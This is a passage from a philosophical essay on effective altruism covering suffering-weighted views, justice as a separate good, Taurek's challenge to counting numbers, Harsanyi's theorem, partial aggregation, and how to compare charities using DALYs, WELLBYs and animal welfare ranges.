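Part of the problem remains even without the killing. If the only suffering ever to occur in a paradise were one stubbed toe, the strong view implies that it would be better for all the inhabitants to vanish painlessly by natural accident than to live. Traditional utilitarianism does not imply this. Knutsson deliberately focuses on killing and mostly sets this question aside. His only direct answer is that the inhabitants' joys were never worth anything. Unless that is true, the strong view should be rejected. The weak view avoids the problem because a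 stubbed toe matters very little even when given five times the weight.

Giving suffering more weight than happiness often makes no difference to a donor's choice. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving 3 and −8, but rated caged laying hens −8 and −7. Anyone who accepts those ratings has reason to help the hens, even without giving suffering extra weight. The weighting matters far more in deciding whether to prevent human extinction, because most of the case for preventing it may rest on future happiness.

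### Goods other than welfare

Welfarists judge outcomes by welfare alone. Moore thought one version of this view, that pleasure is the only good, was absurd because it implies that a world of pleasure without knowledge, love or beauty would be better than a world with all of these and very slightly less pleasure. A welfarist can avoid this conclusion by counting knowledge, love and accomplishment as parts of a person's welfare. Justice, art and species are harder to count this way, because their value does not seem to consist in being good for anyone in particular.

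In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth, who spends their final hours destroying every living thing within reach. If they destroy only plants, no one's welfare falls, yet most people think they do something wrong. The welfarist has to say that this intuition comes from ordinary life, where destroying forests does harm people and animals.

Korsgaard's distinctions allow an intermediate position. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, observes that environmentalists who speak of intrinsic value in nature usually mean that nature is more than a means to human ends. People can value a rare orchid as an end even if its value comes from its place in their lives. But this kind of value would give the last person on Earth no reason to spare the orchid if that person had never cared for orchids.

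Crisp and Pummer think that justice is a separate aim, which people could pursue as systematically as effective altruists pursue welfare. They call this possible project Effective Justice. It combines two principles:

- **Impartial Justice**: everyone has a reason to promote justice for all individuals, regardless of race, gender or any special relationship.
- **Maximising Justice**: other things being equal, the more justice an act would promote, the stronger the reason to do it.

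They argue that this reason differs from a reason to increase welfare. In their example, a man called Donald is about to commit some small injustices and some large ones, and you can prevent only one set. Even if people would be equally well off either way, it seems better to prevent the large ones. They make similar points about one's own unjust acts, unjust institutions and unjust distributions.

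Crisp and Pummer give the example of a donor with $60,000 to spend on justice in education. The donor could pay a fairly poor American's fees at an elite university, or help Oxfam build several schools for hundreds of girls in the developing world. They think the schools would do more for justice. A donor who cares about justice should therefore compare options as carefully as one who cares about malaria, and should not assume that the nearest injustice is the most important.

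They also explain why not everything of value could support a project like this. For some goods, there may be a point beyond which more adds little. They suggest that ten thousand species might be enough, and that winning a third Nobel Prize matters less than winning the first. They see no such limit for justice or for helping people. The reason to prevent an injustice of a given size is as strong after a thousand successes as it was at the start.

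Justice is nonetheless harder to add up than welfare. A charity might make the distribution of wealth fairer while strengthening an unjust institution, and there may be no single quantity of justice that combines the two effects. Crisp and Pummer also imagine harming child A by 10 to benefit child B by 20, and then harming B by 10 to benefit A by 20. Each act may be unjust, yet together they leave both children 10 better off and may promote justice. Welfare raises no such puzzle, since each act adds 10 and the two together add 20.

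Their work gives qualified support to MacAskill's assumption that the best ways of promoting welfare are broadly the best ways of promoting the good. They expect the charities that do the most for the extremely poor to also rank highly for justice. They expect less overlap if the top priority is helping animals or preventing human extinction, partly because it is unclear how far justice extends to animals and future people.

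The two aims are likely to conflict over past wrongs, even when the people wronged are still alive. Suppose a company cheated a group of workers who have since become comfortably off, and a donor could either fund their claim for compensation or spend the money on bed nets. The nets would do far more for welfare, but if injustice is bad in itself, the workers' claim still counts for something. Crisp and Pummer do not say how much, so a donor would have to decide how many prevented cases of malaria would outweigh it.

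## Whether benefits to different people add up

When Crisp and Pummer add one child's gain of 10 to another child's gain of 10, they assume that benefits to different people can be added together. Anyone who tries to do "the most good" assumes this too, unless every option helps the same people. The American philosopher John Taurek rejected the assumption. If he was right, a donor choosing between a guide dog for one person and eye surgery for two thousand others has no reason to prefer the surgery merely because it helps more people. "The most good" would then refer to nothing in most of the choices that effective altruists discuss.

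### Taurek's challenge

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek thinks it is permissible to save David. He would toss a coin to give all six the same chance, and would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty others. But he thinks that someone with the drug must save somebody, and must not save only two of the five when there is enough for all of them.

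Taurek's main reason is that no one person suffers the combined harm. If fifty people each have a minor headache, their headaches do not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Likewise, when five people die, each loses only one life. Taurek also refused to call the five deaths worse than David's unless he could explain for whom they were worse. They are worse for the five people, but David's death is worse for David.

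Taurek also argues that if the drug were David's, he could take it himself without wronging the five. He thinks that if David may save himself, anyone else who has the drug may save David too.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission is to save *himself*, so a bystander doesn't share it. Most people think a man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, but they don't conclude that a third party who could save either the arm or the life, without sacrificing anything, may choose the arm.

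Parfit also finds nothing mysterious in a sum of suffering. Someone might judge fifty minor headaches over a lifetime to be worse than a single migraine because they involve more suffering in total. In the same sense, there is about as much suffering if fifty people have one such headache each. C. S. Lewis had written that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain, since no one feels the pain of all of them. Parfit asks why Lewis did not also require that someone feel the whole sum at a single time, which would imply that a long illness contains no more suffering than its worst moment.

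This shows that the total makes sense, but not that it matters morally. A person who has all fifty headaches has to live through them and would rather have the migraine, but nobody is in that position when fifty people have one headache each. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants Taurek that five people's losses are no greater *as* losses than one person's, but asks why it follows that the additional losses should count for nothing.

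### Breaking a tie

Parfit's essay ends with the claim that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon turned this into an argument that doesn't require adding up people's claims. Suppose Al is stranded on one rock and Bob on another, and a boat can reach only one of them. Their claims balance, so a coin toss seems fair. Now suppose Cait is on the rock with Bob. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, they act just as they would if she were not there, so her life has apparently made no difference. To give it any weight, the rescuer must let it break the tie. The argument fits Scanlon's refusal to combine different people's claims. He writes, in a passage that Otsuka quotes, that whether a principle is justifiable "depends only on various individuals' reasons for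 objecting" to it and its alternatives.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that Taurek can resist this, and compares Taurek's view to a voting rule. Under majority rule, Cait's vote breaks the tie between Al and Bob. Under a rule that requires unanimity, the deadlock remains after she joins Bob, but she has the same veto as the other two. Both rules treat voters as equals, because swapping two voters' names never changes the result. Equal concern for Al, Bob and Cait therefore doesn't determine whether to count them by majority or by veto.

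Kamm has another argument:

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody.
2. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone.
3. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al alone.

Muñoz accepts the first step on Taurek's behalf and rejects the second. A career in journalism may be neither better nor worse than a career in art without being exactly as good, and raising the journalist's salary by £100 a year need not make journalism the better career. The same may be true of two people's lives. If so, adding Cait's life to Bob's need not make the pair better than Al's.

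Taurek's view implies an odd ranking. Saving Bob alone is no worse than saving Al, and saving Al is no worse than saving Bob and Cait, yet saving Bob alone is worse than saving Bob and Cait. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek cannot avoid this ranking but can make sense of it by giving each outcome a separate score for each person instead of a single number. In the order Al, Bob, Cait, saving Al scores (1, 0, 0) and saving the other two scores (0, 1, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher for someone and lower for nobody. Muñoz finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible", but conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will refute it.

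Barnett tries to supply one in *Save the Five*. Six people each have a different number from 1 to 6, and someone has rolled a die. The person whose number came up is on a small island, and the other five are on a big one. The rescuers don't know the result and can send their ship to only one island. Each person has a 5/6 chance of survival if the ship goes to the big island and a 1/6 chance if it goes to the small one.

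Now suppose the rescuers could decide separately, for each of the six, whether to save that person if their number came up or if it did not, which gives 64 possible combinations. Whichever combination the rescuers start from, they can raise the survival chance of anyone who has only a 1/6 chance to 5/6 without affecting anyone else, and it seems wrong not to. Once they have done this for everybody, they have chosen to save the five on the big island without ever adding one person's loss to another's.

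Someone could prefer a combination that might save all six. Suppose the rescuers save person 1 only if person 1's number comes up, and save each of the others only if their own number does not. Then all six survive with probability 1/6, and otherwise four do. But this cuts person 1's chance of survival from 5/6 to 1/6 and improves nobody else's, which is hard to justify to person 1.

Taurek's defenders have a better reply: rescuers often know who is on which island. Barnett doubts that learning a name or seeing a photograph could cancel a duty to save the five. Knowing the six people's lives in detail might, but then Taurek's view would apply only to people whom we know well and don't especially care about. Donors to distant charities don't have such detailed knowledge of the people they help. Barnett's argument therefore fits charity better than the case of David, and it is the best answer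 to Taurek that effective altruists have. However, it covers only harms of the same size and doesn't address how to weigh deaths against headaches.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Weighing unequal harms requires a fuller theory. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding-up for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from assumptions about risk:

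1. Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, which is expected value with utility as the measure.
2. An observer who judges for society as a whole also ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale of social value.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. (Economists call this Pareto indifference.)

From these it follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

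*V* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

If the observer also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

A two-person example shows where the sum comes from. *V*(5, 5) is the social value of an outcome in which Ada and Ben each have a utility of 5, and *V*(0, 0) is set at 0. The example assumes, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) does in its version of the theorem, that every combination of utilities is possible.

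- A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives Ada and Ben an expected utility of 5 each. Both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5), so the observer must be too. Hence *V*(5, 5) = ½*V*(10, 0) + ½*V*(0, 10).
- A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 0) is, by the same reasoning, exactly as good as a certain (5, 0). Hence ½*V*(10, 0) = *V*(5, 0), and likewise ½*V*(0, 10) = *V*(0, 5).
- Therefore *V*(5, 5) = *V*(5, 0) + *V*(0, 5).

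The argument does not depend on the number 5. The value of any outcome is the sum of a part that depends only on Ada and a part that depends only on Ben, and each part rises in proportion to that person's utility.

The theorem leaves the weights open, so Ada could count a thousand times as much as Ben. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no such theorem could guarantee equal weights without first giving meaning to the scale of each person's utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) needs a further step to reach equal weights. An effective altruist has to add impartiality and a common scale for different people's welfare.

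Critics have objected to each part of the argument. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just handing the kidney to one of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good, an observer who follows expected utility must think the toss no better than giving the kidney directly to either patient. A defender can answer that unfair treatment is itself bad for the patient who suffers it, so going without the kidney is a worse outcome for that patient if no coin was tossed.

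People who care about equality tend to reject Pareto indifference instead. The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives Ada and Ben the same prospects as a certain (5, 5), but it always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone can reasonably prefer (5, 5) for that reason, even if neither Ada nor Ben does.

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem was about welfare. Utility in the theorem is a number that represents how a person ranks lotteries. Suppose everyone is cautious and ranks lotteries by the expected *square root* of their welfare. Under the theorem, the observer would then add up square roots of welfare, whereas a utilitarian would add up welfare itself. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem" and denied that it concerns utilitarianism properly speaking. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the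 Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the objection as being that Harsanyi's theory of utility only ranks things, whereas utilitarians need to measure them.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning that utility could fail to match, so Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism went as far as anyone could coherently ask. This is persuasive if we can only measure how much better one life is than another by the risks a person would take to get it. Someone who thinks that pleasures have measurable intensities can still ask whether utility tracks them.

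*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately when his assumptions nearly hold, so small departures from them may not matter much. But Taurek's departure is not small. To rank lotteries by expected utility, the observer must be able to rank any two outcomes, including David's survival and the survival of the five. Taurek denies that any such overall ranking exists, so the theorem can persuade only people who already believe in one.

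### A death or a million headaches

People who believe that benefits add up disagree about how they do. Suppose you can either save Carl's life or cure the headaches of a million people. Carl has had 5,625 units of welfare so far and would have another 10,000 if he lived, for a lifetime total of 15,625. Each headache takes away 1 unit, and the people who have them will also have lifetime totals of about 15,625.

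On the **total view**, the headaches add up to a loss of 1,000,000 units and the death is a loss of 10,000, so we should cure the headaches. More than 10,000 headaches would be enough to outweigh the death.

**Prioritarianism** is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to make this precise is to add up the square roots of people's lifetime welfare. Carl's death lowers the square root of his welfare from 125 to 75, a loss of 50. A headache lowers the square root of a lifetime welfare of 15,625 by about 0.004, so it takes about 12,500 headaches to outweigh Carl's death, and a million is still far more than enough. A scale that gave more priority to the worse off would raise the number, but as long as each headache counts for some fixed amount, enough of them will outweigh his death.

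**Partly aggregative views** let harms add up only when they are serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. On these views, five deaths outweigh one, and perhaps a thousand cases of paralysis do too, but no number of headaches does, because a headache is too trivial compared with a death.

| View | Headaches that outweigh Carl's death | One death or five |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 10,000 | Prevent the five |
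| Prioritarian, on the square-root scale | About 12,500 | Prevent the five |
| Partly aggregative | No number | Prevent the five |
| Taurek | No number | Either |

The partly aggregative verdicts match what most people think, but they are hard to combine into a theory. It seems right to save a thousand people from paralysis rather than one from death, and a million from losing a hand rather than a thousand from paralysis. We can continue with slightly smaller harms to far more people until we reach headaches. Each step looks acceptable because the two harms are close in size, but together the steps imply that we should prevent enough headaches rather than one death. Defenders of partial aggregation reject that conclusion, so they must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive, meaning that an option that beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats.

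Risk causes another problem. Suppose each of the million people can take a pill that cures the headache but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. On the figures above, the risk is an average loss of 0.01 units per person and the cure is worth 1, so taking the pill is sensible. If they all take it, about one of them will die. Few people would object, although the result is one death in exchange for a million cured headaches. The pill differs from Carl's case because each person runs a risk for their own benefit, while Carl gets nothing from curing other people's headaches. But donors also usually choose between policies without knowing who will die, and in that respect their choices are more like the pill case than Carl's.

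Parfit considers whether priority for the worst off could explain our reluctance to let many small pains outweigh a great one. Suppose many people spent yesterday in agony, while one other person had only minor pain. Today we can spare that one person a day of agony or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. Anyone we don't help will suffer the same total over the two days, a day of agony and a day of minor pain, so priority for the worst off gives us no reason to favour the single person. Someone who would still help that person needs a different reason. Parfit suggests that the urgency of a person's claim may not correspond to how bad the outcome is. We could then hold that a million headaches are worse than a death but that we should still prevent the death. An effective altruist who accepts this will sometimes have to choose between answering the most urgent claim and doing the most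 good.

It is also unclear whether small harms should break ties. In one of Kamm's cases, you can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. Many people would toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, defend that answer as fair, because using the sore throat to break the tie would deprive someone of a 50 per cent chance of living. They think no number of sore throats could outweigh that chance, and they show that this explanation creates new difficulties for theories of aggregation, including some that seemed to handle the original case.

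On every view except Taurek's, it is better to prevent five malaria deaths than one, and to fund surgery for two thousand blind people than a guide dog for one, so these disputes matter less to donors than they might seem to. The views differ when a donor must choose between giving a very large number of people a very small benefit, such as slightly better sleep, and giving a few people a large one.

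### The people who are hardest to help

A donor who counts everyone equally may still seem to abandon people who are expensive to help. In 2016 Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, told the magazine *Third Sector* that it would be wrong to apply effective altruism to all of Oxfam's work. The same money might put fewer children in school in South Sudan, where the obstacles are great, than in a cheaper country such as Bangladesh. But Goldring thought Oxfam should not work only in cheaper countries, because that would abandon the children in South Sudan.

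Chappell replies that a charity abandons more people when it chooses to help fewer. Suppose the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 more in Bangladesh. Some children will go without help whatever Oxfam does, and choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more of them without it. Working in both countries would still leave out some children in each, even if it seems to leave out nobody. Chappell thinks that individuals matter and groups do not, so it would be unfair to pass over a Bangladeshi child because Oxfam has already helped other Bangladeshis. He allows that the first few educated people in a country may do a great deal for its development. If so, schooling in South Sudan may be the better option even by effective altruists' own standards.

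The reply answers the charge that effective altruism would "abandon" people, but Goldring also said that it could exclude those who most need help. Prioritarians would agree that this matters, but they must still decide how much. To choose South Sudan, a donor must give a child's schooling there more than ten times the weight of a child's schooling in Bangladesh. On the square-root scale, a benefit counts ten times as much only for someone with a hundredth of the welfare. South Sudanese children may be much worse off than Bangladeshi children, but probably not by that much. A donor who gives even more priority to the worse off could still choose South Sudan without getting the numbers wrong.

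Another objection is that if donors always choose the country where helping is cheaper, children in the more expensive one never get a chance of being helped, and the wars and bad roads that make them more expensive to help also make their lives worse. Chappell asks why the luck of being born in the cheaper country should not already count as a lottery, though he thinks critics could develop this sort of objection further. One answer is that a lottery is fair only if everyone starts with a chance, and the South Sudanese children never had one.

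Donors could hold an actual lottery between the two programmes. A coin toss would educate 550 children on average. The philosopher Jens Timmermann has proposed giving each person one ticket and helping whoever wins, along with anyone who can be helped at the same time. Bangladesh would then win ten times out of eleven, and the average would be about 918. Every child would have some chance, but on average 82 fewer would be educated than if donors always chose Bangladesh. That is a considerable loss, but it would not be absurd for a donor who cares about fairness as well as welfare to accept it.

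### Whether "good" can stand alone

Taurek's question of *for whom* an outcome is worse is part of a wider argument about the word "good". In his 1956 paper "Good and Evil", the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that "good" works like "big" rather than "red". A red car is both red and a car, but a big flea is not big in general, and a good burglar need not be a good person. Geach held that "good" makes sense only with a noun that sets a standard, such as "knife", and he thought "event" was too empty a word to set one.

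The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued similarly that whatever is good is good *in some way*. It may be good for a person, good at chess or good to eat, but nothing is simply good. If she and Geach are right, asking which charity does the most good is like asking which of two things is bigger without saying whether "bigger" means taller or heavier.

In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), Philippa Foot argued that we can speak sensibly of good states of affairs only from within a virtue. A benevolent person wants others to flourish, and so can call it better if a flood drowns fewer people. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice may forbid what would help most. Foot held that when it does, there is no standpoint outside the virtues from which to say that acting justly led to a worse result.

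Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, uses this against the project. She believes that values are part of the world but visible only to people with a developed moral sensibility, and that an action is right when it responds justly to its circumstances. Sometimes the right response is to promote other people's welfare, and sometimes it is to give people what they are owed. In cases of the second kind, Crary thinks it a mistake to say that we did the right thing at the cost of a morally worse result, because the result is then "morally best". It follows, she argues, that effective altruists have no neutral scale on which to rank everything a person might do, and their talk of "most good" is confused. (She adds that this confusion leads them to misjudge movements for political change.)

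One reply is that we can compare outcomes without calling any of them simply good, because Thomson's argument doesn't apply to the phrase "better for". If a flood harms everyone in a valley and benefits nobody, it is worse for all of them, and that is reason enough to prevent it. The reply is less successful when interests conflict. The eye surgery is better for two thousand people and the guide dog is better for one, but neither fact is enough to rank the two options.

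Barnett's argument helps because it relies only on what is better for each person. If the donor doesn't know who needs what, funding the surgery gives each of the 2,001 people by far the better prospect, as it does behind the veil of ignorance. "The most good" can then be shorthand for what gives each person the best chance, and Geach and Thomson have no reason to object to that. This reading fails when the donor knows who will lose. For example, a policy of funding schools in Bangladesh doesn't improve the prospects of a child in South Sudan, unless we imagine that the child might have been born in either country.

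A second reply is to accept Foot's position and argue that the project needs only a ranking within benevolence. MacAskill and Pummer define the project as covering only resources already set aside for doing good and staying within side constraints. Chappell describes the aim as finding the best ways of *helping others*. Someone who pursues this aim can ask which of two charities helps people more without claiming that helping is all of morality or that every just act can be ranked on the same scale. Crary herself grants that it makes sense to speak of good states of affairs when the situation calls for benevolence.

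Crary could answer that benevolence also takes judgement, because a person needs some sense of justice to recognise when to help and to tell real help from condescension. That is true, but it does not make comparison impossible. A nurse in a crowded emergency ward may need great sensitivity to see what each patient is going through, but can still decide to treat the five people who will die without help before the one with a sprained ankle. Foot's benevolent person would do the same, and would rather the flood drowned five people than fifty.

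The narrower reading requires effective altruists to give up some of their claims. They can no longer treat justice as a cause to rank against malaria by its results, at least where justice concerns what people are owed rather than how well their lives go. They also cannot simply assume, as Singer does, that a fully ethical life is one that does the most good, or be drawn, as Chappell is, to the view that helping people more is always morally better. Those claims need a scale that covers all of morality, and Harsanyi's theorem does not provide one, because it starts with an observer who already has a complete ranking. A donor who pays for cheated workers to recover their wages helps people less than one who buys bed nets, but for someone who agrees with Foot, it does not follow that the first donor has done less good overall.

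## Comparing interventions across causes

A donor who wants to help others as much as possible has to compare kinds of help that have little in common. Bed nets prevent deaths, therapy relieves depression, cage-free campaigns change how hens live, and work on pandemics may protect people who don't exist yet. Each comparison depends partly on facts, such as how many children bed nets save, and partly on moral judgements, such as how bad it is for a child to die at age two. The moral judgements matter more when the options are less alike.

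### One illness against another

Health economists compare illnesses using the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is a year of healthy life lost. Each year that someone loses by dying early counts as one DALY. A year lived with an illness counts as a fraction, from 0 for no disability to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a year of blindness counts as 0.2, a man who is blind for his last 20 years loses the equivalent of 4 healthy years. A child who dies at two instead of 62 loses 60, so preventing the child's death counts as much as preventing fifteen cases like the man's. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures healthy years gained instead, so two years at half of full health make one QALY.

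Doctors can find out how long people stay blind, but they cannot derive the weight of 0.2 from medical data alone. Researchers get such weights by asking the public how many years with an illness would be as good as a given number of healthy years, and the answers may be poor guesses. Plant, McGuire and Dupret, in *The elephant in the bednet*, cite a study of elderly Swedes in which 1.8 per cent were in states rated worse than death by QALY weights. Of those people, 45 per cent said they were happy or fairly happy. Researchers must also judge how bad it is to die at different ages. Until 2010 the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide tally of illness in DALYs, treated death at ten as worse than death in infancy. The next version reversed the order and counted a stillbirth as no loss.

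These judgements matter little to a donor choosing between two ways of preventing young children's deaths, because that choice is mostly empirical. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life with the money it directed between 2022 and 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for bed nets. A net costs only about $6, but most children who receive one would have survived without it. An older calculation that GiveWell (2017) reproduces allowed for this and still came to just $200 per life, because it assumed that a hundred nets at $10 each would save one child a year for five years.

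None of these figures is the cost of saving the next life. Suppose a malaria programme spends its first $1 million where the disease is worst and saves 400 children. The second million saves 200 and the third saves 100. The programme has saved 700 children at an average of about $4,300 each, but a new donor's money will go to a fourth area, where saving a child probably costs more than $10,000.

GiveWell's own grants show a similar gap. It compares them with the value of the extra consumption that cash provides to people living on about $2.15 a day. In 2025 it generally considered grants that it expected to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as this benchmark, and its grants averaged about 16 times. A grant that only just qualified therefore did about half as much good per dollar as the average one.

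Dividing total money by total lives saved can mislead even as an average. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives. The $427 million includes money for family planning, research and raising incomes, while the 86,000 covers only grants whose main purposes included preventing deaths. The result of roughly $5,000 per life therefore doesn't confirm the published figures, although it is close to them.

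GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* raises a less obvious problem. Nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A reach the same young children repeatedly, but GiveWell's calculations treat each year's survivors as different children. If the programmes keep rescuing the same frail children, they might in the worst case save 80 per cent fewer lives than GiveWell thought. Saving a life with nets would then cost $27,500 instead of $5,500. How often this happens is an empirical question, but it is less clear how to count the lives saved. If a child would have died at age one without a net and at age two without medicine, both were necessary, but only one child is alive as a result.

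### Saving lives and improving them

Plant and colleagues work at the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effects on how people rate their own lives. They ask readers to imagine having $4,500, which at the time was about the cost of saving a child's life with malaria nets. The same money could give four and a half very poor families $1,000 each, about a year's income. DALYs measure the burden of disease, so they can't be used to compare saving the child with reducing the families' poverty.

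GiveWell handles such choices with what it calls moral weights. In 2020 it valued saving a child aged five to nine as much as doubling one person's consumption for 134 years, a figure it reached by combining the views of its staff, its donors and people in the communities it tries to help. Readers can easily find these weights on a separate sheet of GiveWell's workbook and replace them with their own, though this doesn't justify choosing 134.

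The Happier Lives Institute measures benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If therapy raises a depressed woman's rating from 4 to 5 for three years, she gains 3 WELLBYs. For a life saved, the calculation also needs a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. If a bed net saves a child who will live another 60 years at a satisfaction of 4.5, the gain in WELLBYs is 60 times the amount by which 4.5 exceeds the neutral point.

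| Neutral point | Value of each year | Value of 60 years | Women treated for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 270 | 90 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 150 | 50 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −30 | None: saving the child counts as a harm |

Surveys have not settled where the neutral point is. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), an AI-assisted workshop briefing, lists estimates from 0.56 to 6.05. The lowest comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya who said at what point life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from 101 people, probably British, who gave the lowest level at which they would accept an extra year of life. In the largest survey, answers from 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom implied a neutral point of about 2.5. Much of the variation seems to come from the wording. British respondents put the level at which life is no longer worth living at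 1.26, while others put the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. Better surveys could show what people think about each question, but which question identifies a life worth saving is a philosophical matter.

A neutral point of 5 is hard to believe. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, yet 90 per cent of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy. It is much more likely that people can be dissatisfied and still have good lives than that the average Rwandan would be better off dead. A neutral point of 0 is too low, because it implies that nobody's life can be bad, however much they suffer. Somewhere between 1 and 3 seems reasonable, but raising the neutral point from 1 to 3 still reduces the value of the child's 60 years from 210 to 90.

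The method also implies that, at a neutral point of 2, saving someone who will live 60 years at a satisfaction of 7 is worth 300, twice as much as saving the child. Since people in rich countries tend to be more satisfied, this looks like a bias towards them. Plant and colleagues answer that both people have equal worth but one gains more. Someone who finds this unacceptable could give every year of life the same value, but would then have to explain why quality matters when we improve a life and not when we extend one. For donors, the difference in cost usually decides the matter anyway, since few hospitals in rich countries can save a life for close to $5,500.

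#### How bad it is to die

Even with an agreed neutral point, people disagree about how bad death is at different ages. On **deprivationism**, death is bad because of the good years it takes away, so it is worst for the youngest. On the **time-relative interest account**, which McMahan developed, the badness of death also depends on how closely a person is connected to their future self through memories, plans and character, and a baby has hardly any such connection. Plant and colleagues give the example of a five-year-old who would have lived another 65 years. The child loses the equivalent of 65 good years if people become fully connected to their future selves at five, about 21 if it happens at 15, and 12 if it happens at 25. On **Epicureanism**, death is not bad for the person who dies, although it may be terrible for the family.

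Each account has an awkward consequence. Deprivationists have to say when a life begins to count, and any line they draw implies that the worst time to die is just after it, even though dying just before it is no loss. The time-relative account seems to permit a pregnant woman to take a drug that relieves her illness but severely disables her future child, since the foetus has little interest in its own future. Epicureans have to explain why it is good for a healthy child to avoid a painless death.

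#### Therapy against bed nets

In its first comparison, the Happier Lives Institute estimated that group therapy by StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa, produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and cash transfers produce 8. Its estimate for bed nets ranged from 90, assuming deprivationism and a neutral point of 0, to about 6 or 7, assuming Epicureanism or a neutral point of 5. Depending on these assumptions, therapy could be slightly worse than nets or about twelve times better on the same evidence.

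Those numbers are out of date. By November 2024 the institute had reduced its estimate for therapy to about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, and its figure for nets had assumed that preventing a death cost $3,000, not $5,500. If we change only these two numbers and keep deprivationism, nets produce about 50 WELLBYs per $1,000 at a neutral point of 0, about 41 at 1 and about 32 at 2. Both estimates are lower than before, but nets still beat therapy only if the neutral point is below about 1.

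GiveWell's objections to the institute's work on therapy were mostly empirical, and The Unjournal lists four. The institute had to convert depression scores into life satisfaction, and it assumed that the benefits lasted beyond the period the studies measured. Participants may have told interviewers what they wanted to hear, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The institute thought therapy did about eight times as much good as cash, and GiveWell's adjustments reduced this to about twice. In a response to a podcast on *Two big picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*, the institute also described the disagreement as one about how to interpret the evidence. But GiveWell also relied on philosophical assumptions, deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5, which both favour nets.

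Therapy is also unusually hard to measure on this scale. A woman who learns to stop comparing herself with her neighbours may rate her life 6 instead of 5 because she is happier, or because she now means something different by a 6. Adding up points also assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as much of an improvement as going from 7 to 8, which nobody can check directly.

On present evidence, neither nets nor therapy is clearly better, and a donor could reasonably choose either. But nets do several times as much good as cash, except on the assumptions least favourable to saving lives.

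### People and animals

Hens cannot rate their lives from 0 to 10, so Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* compares them with people by welfare range, the difference between the best and worst an individual can feel at a given time. If a human's welfare can vary from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range is a tenth of the human's. The estimates assume hedonism and impartiality between species.

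Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so researchers at Rethink Priorities began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. Based on these theories, they listed more than 90 traits that might accompany stronger feelings, searched the scientific literature for evidence of them in eleven farmed species, and combined the results in several models. They then adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient.

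The median estimates, as fractions of a human's range, were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.056 for salmon and 0.031 for shrimp. The uncertainty is enormous, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869 for chickens. These figures compare how much individuals can feel at a time, and people live much longer than chickens, so they do not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

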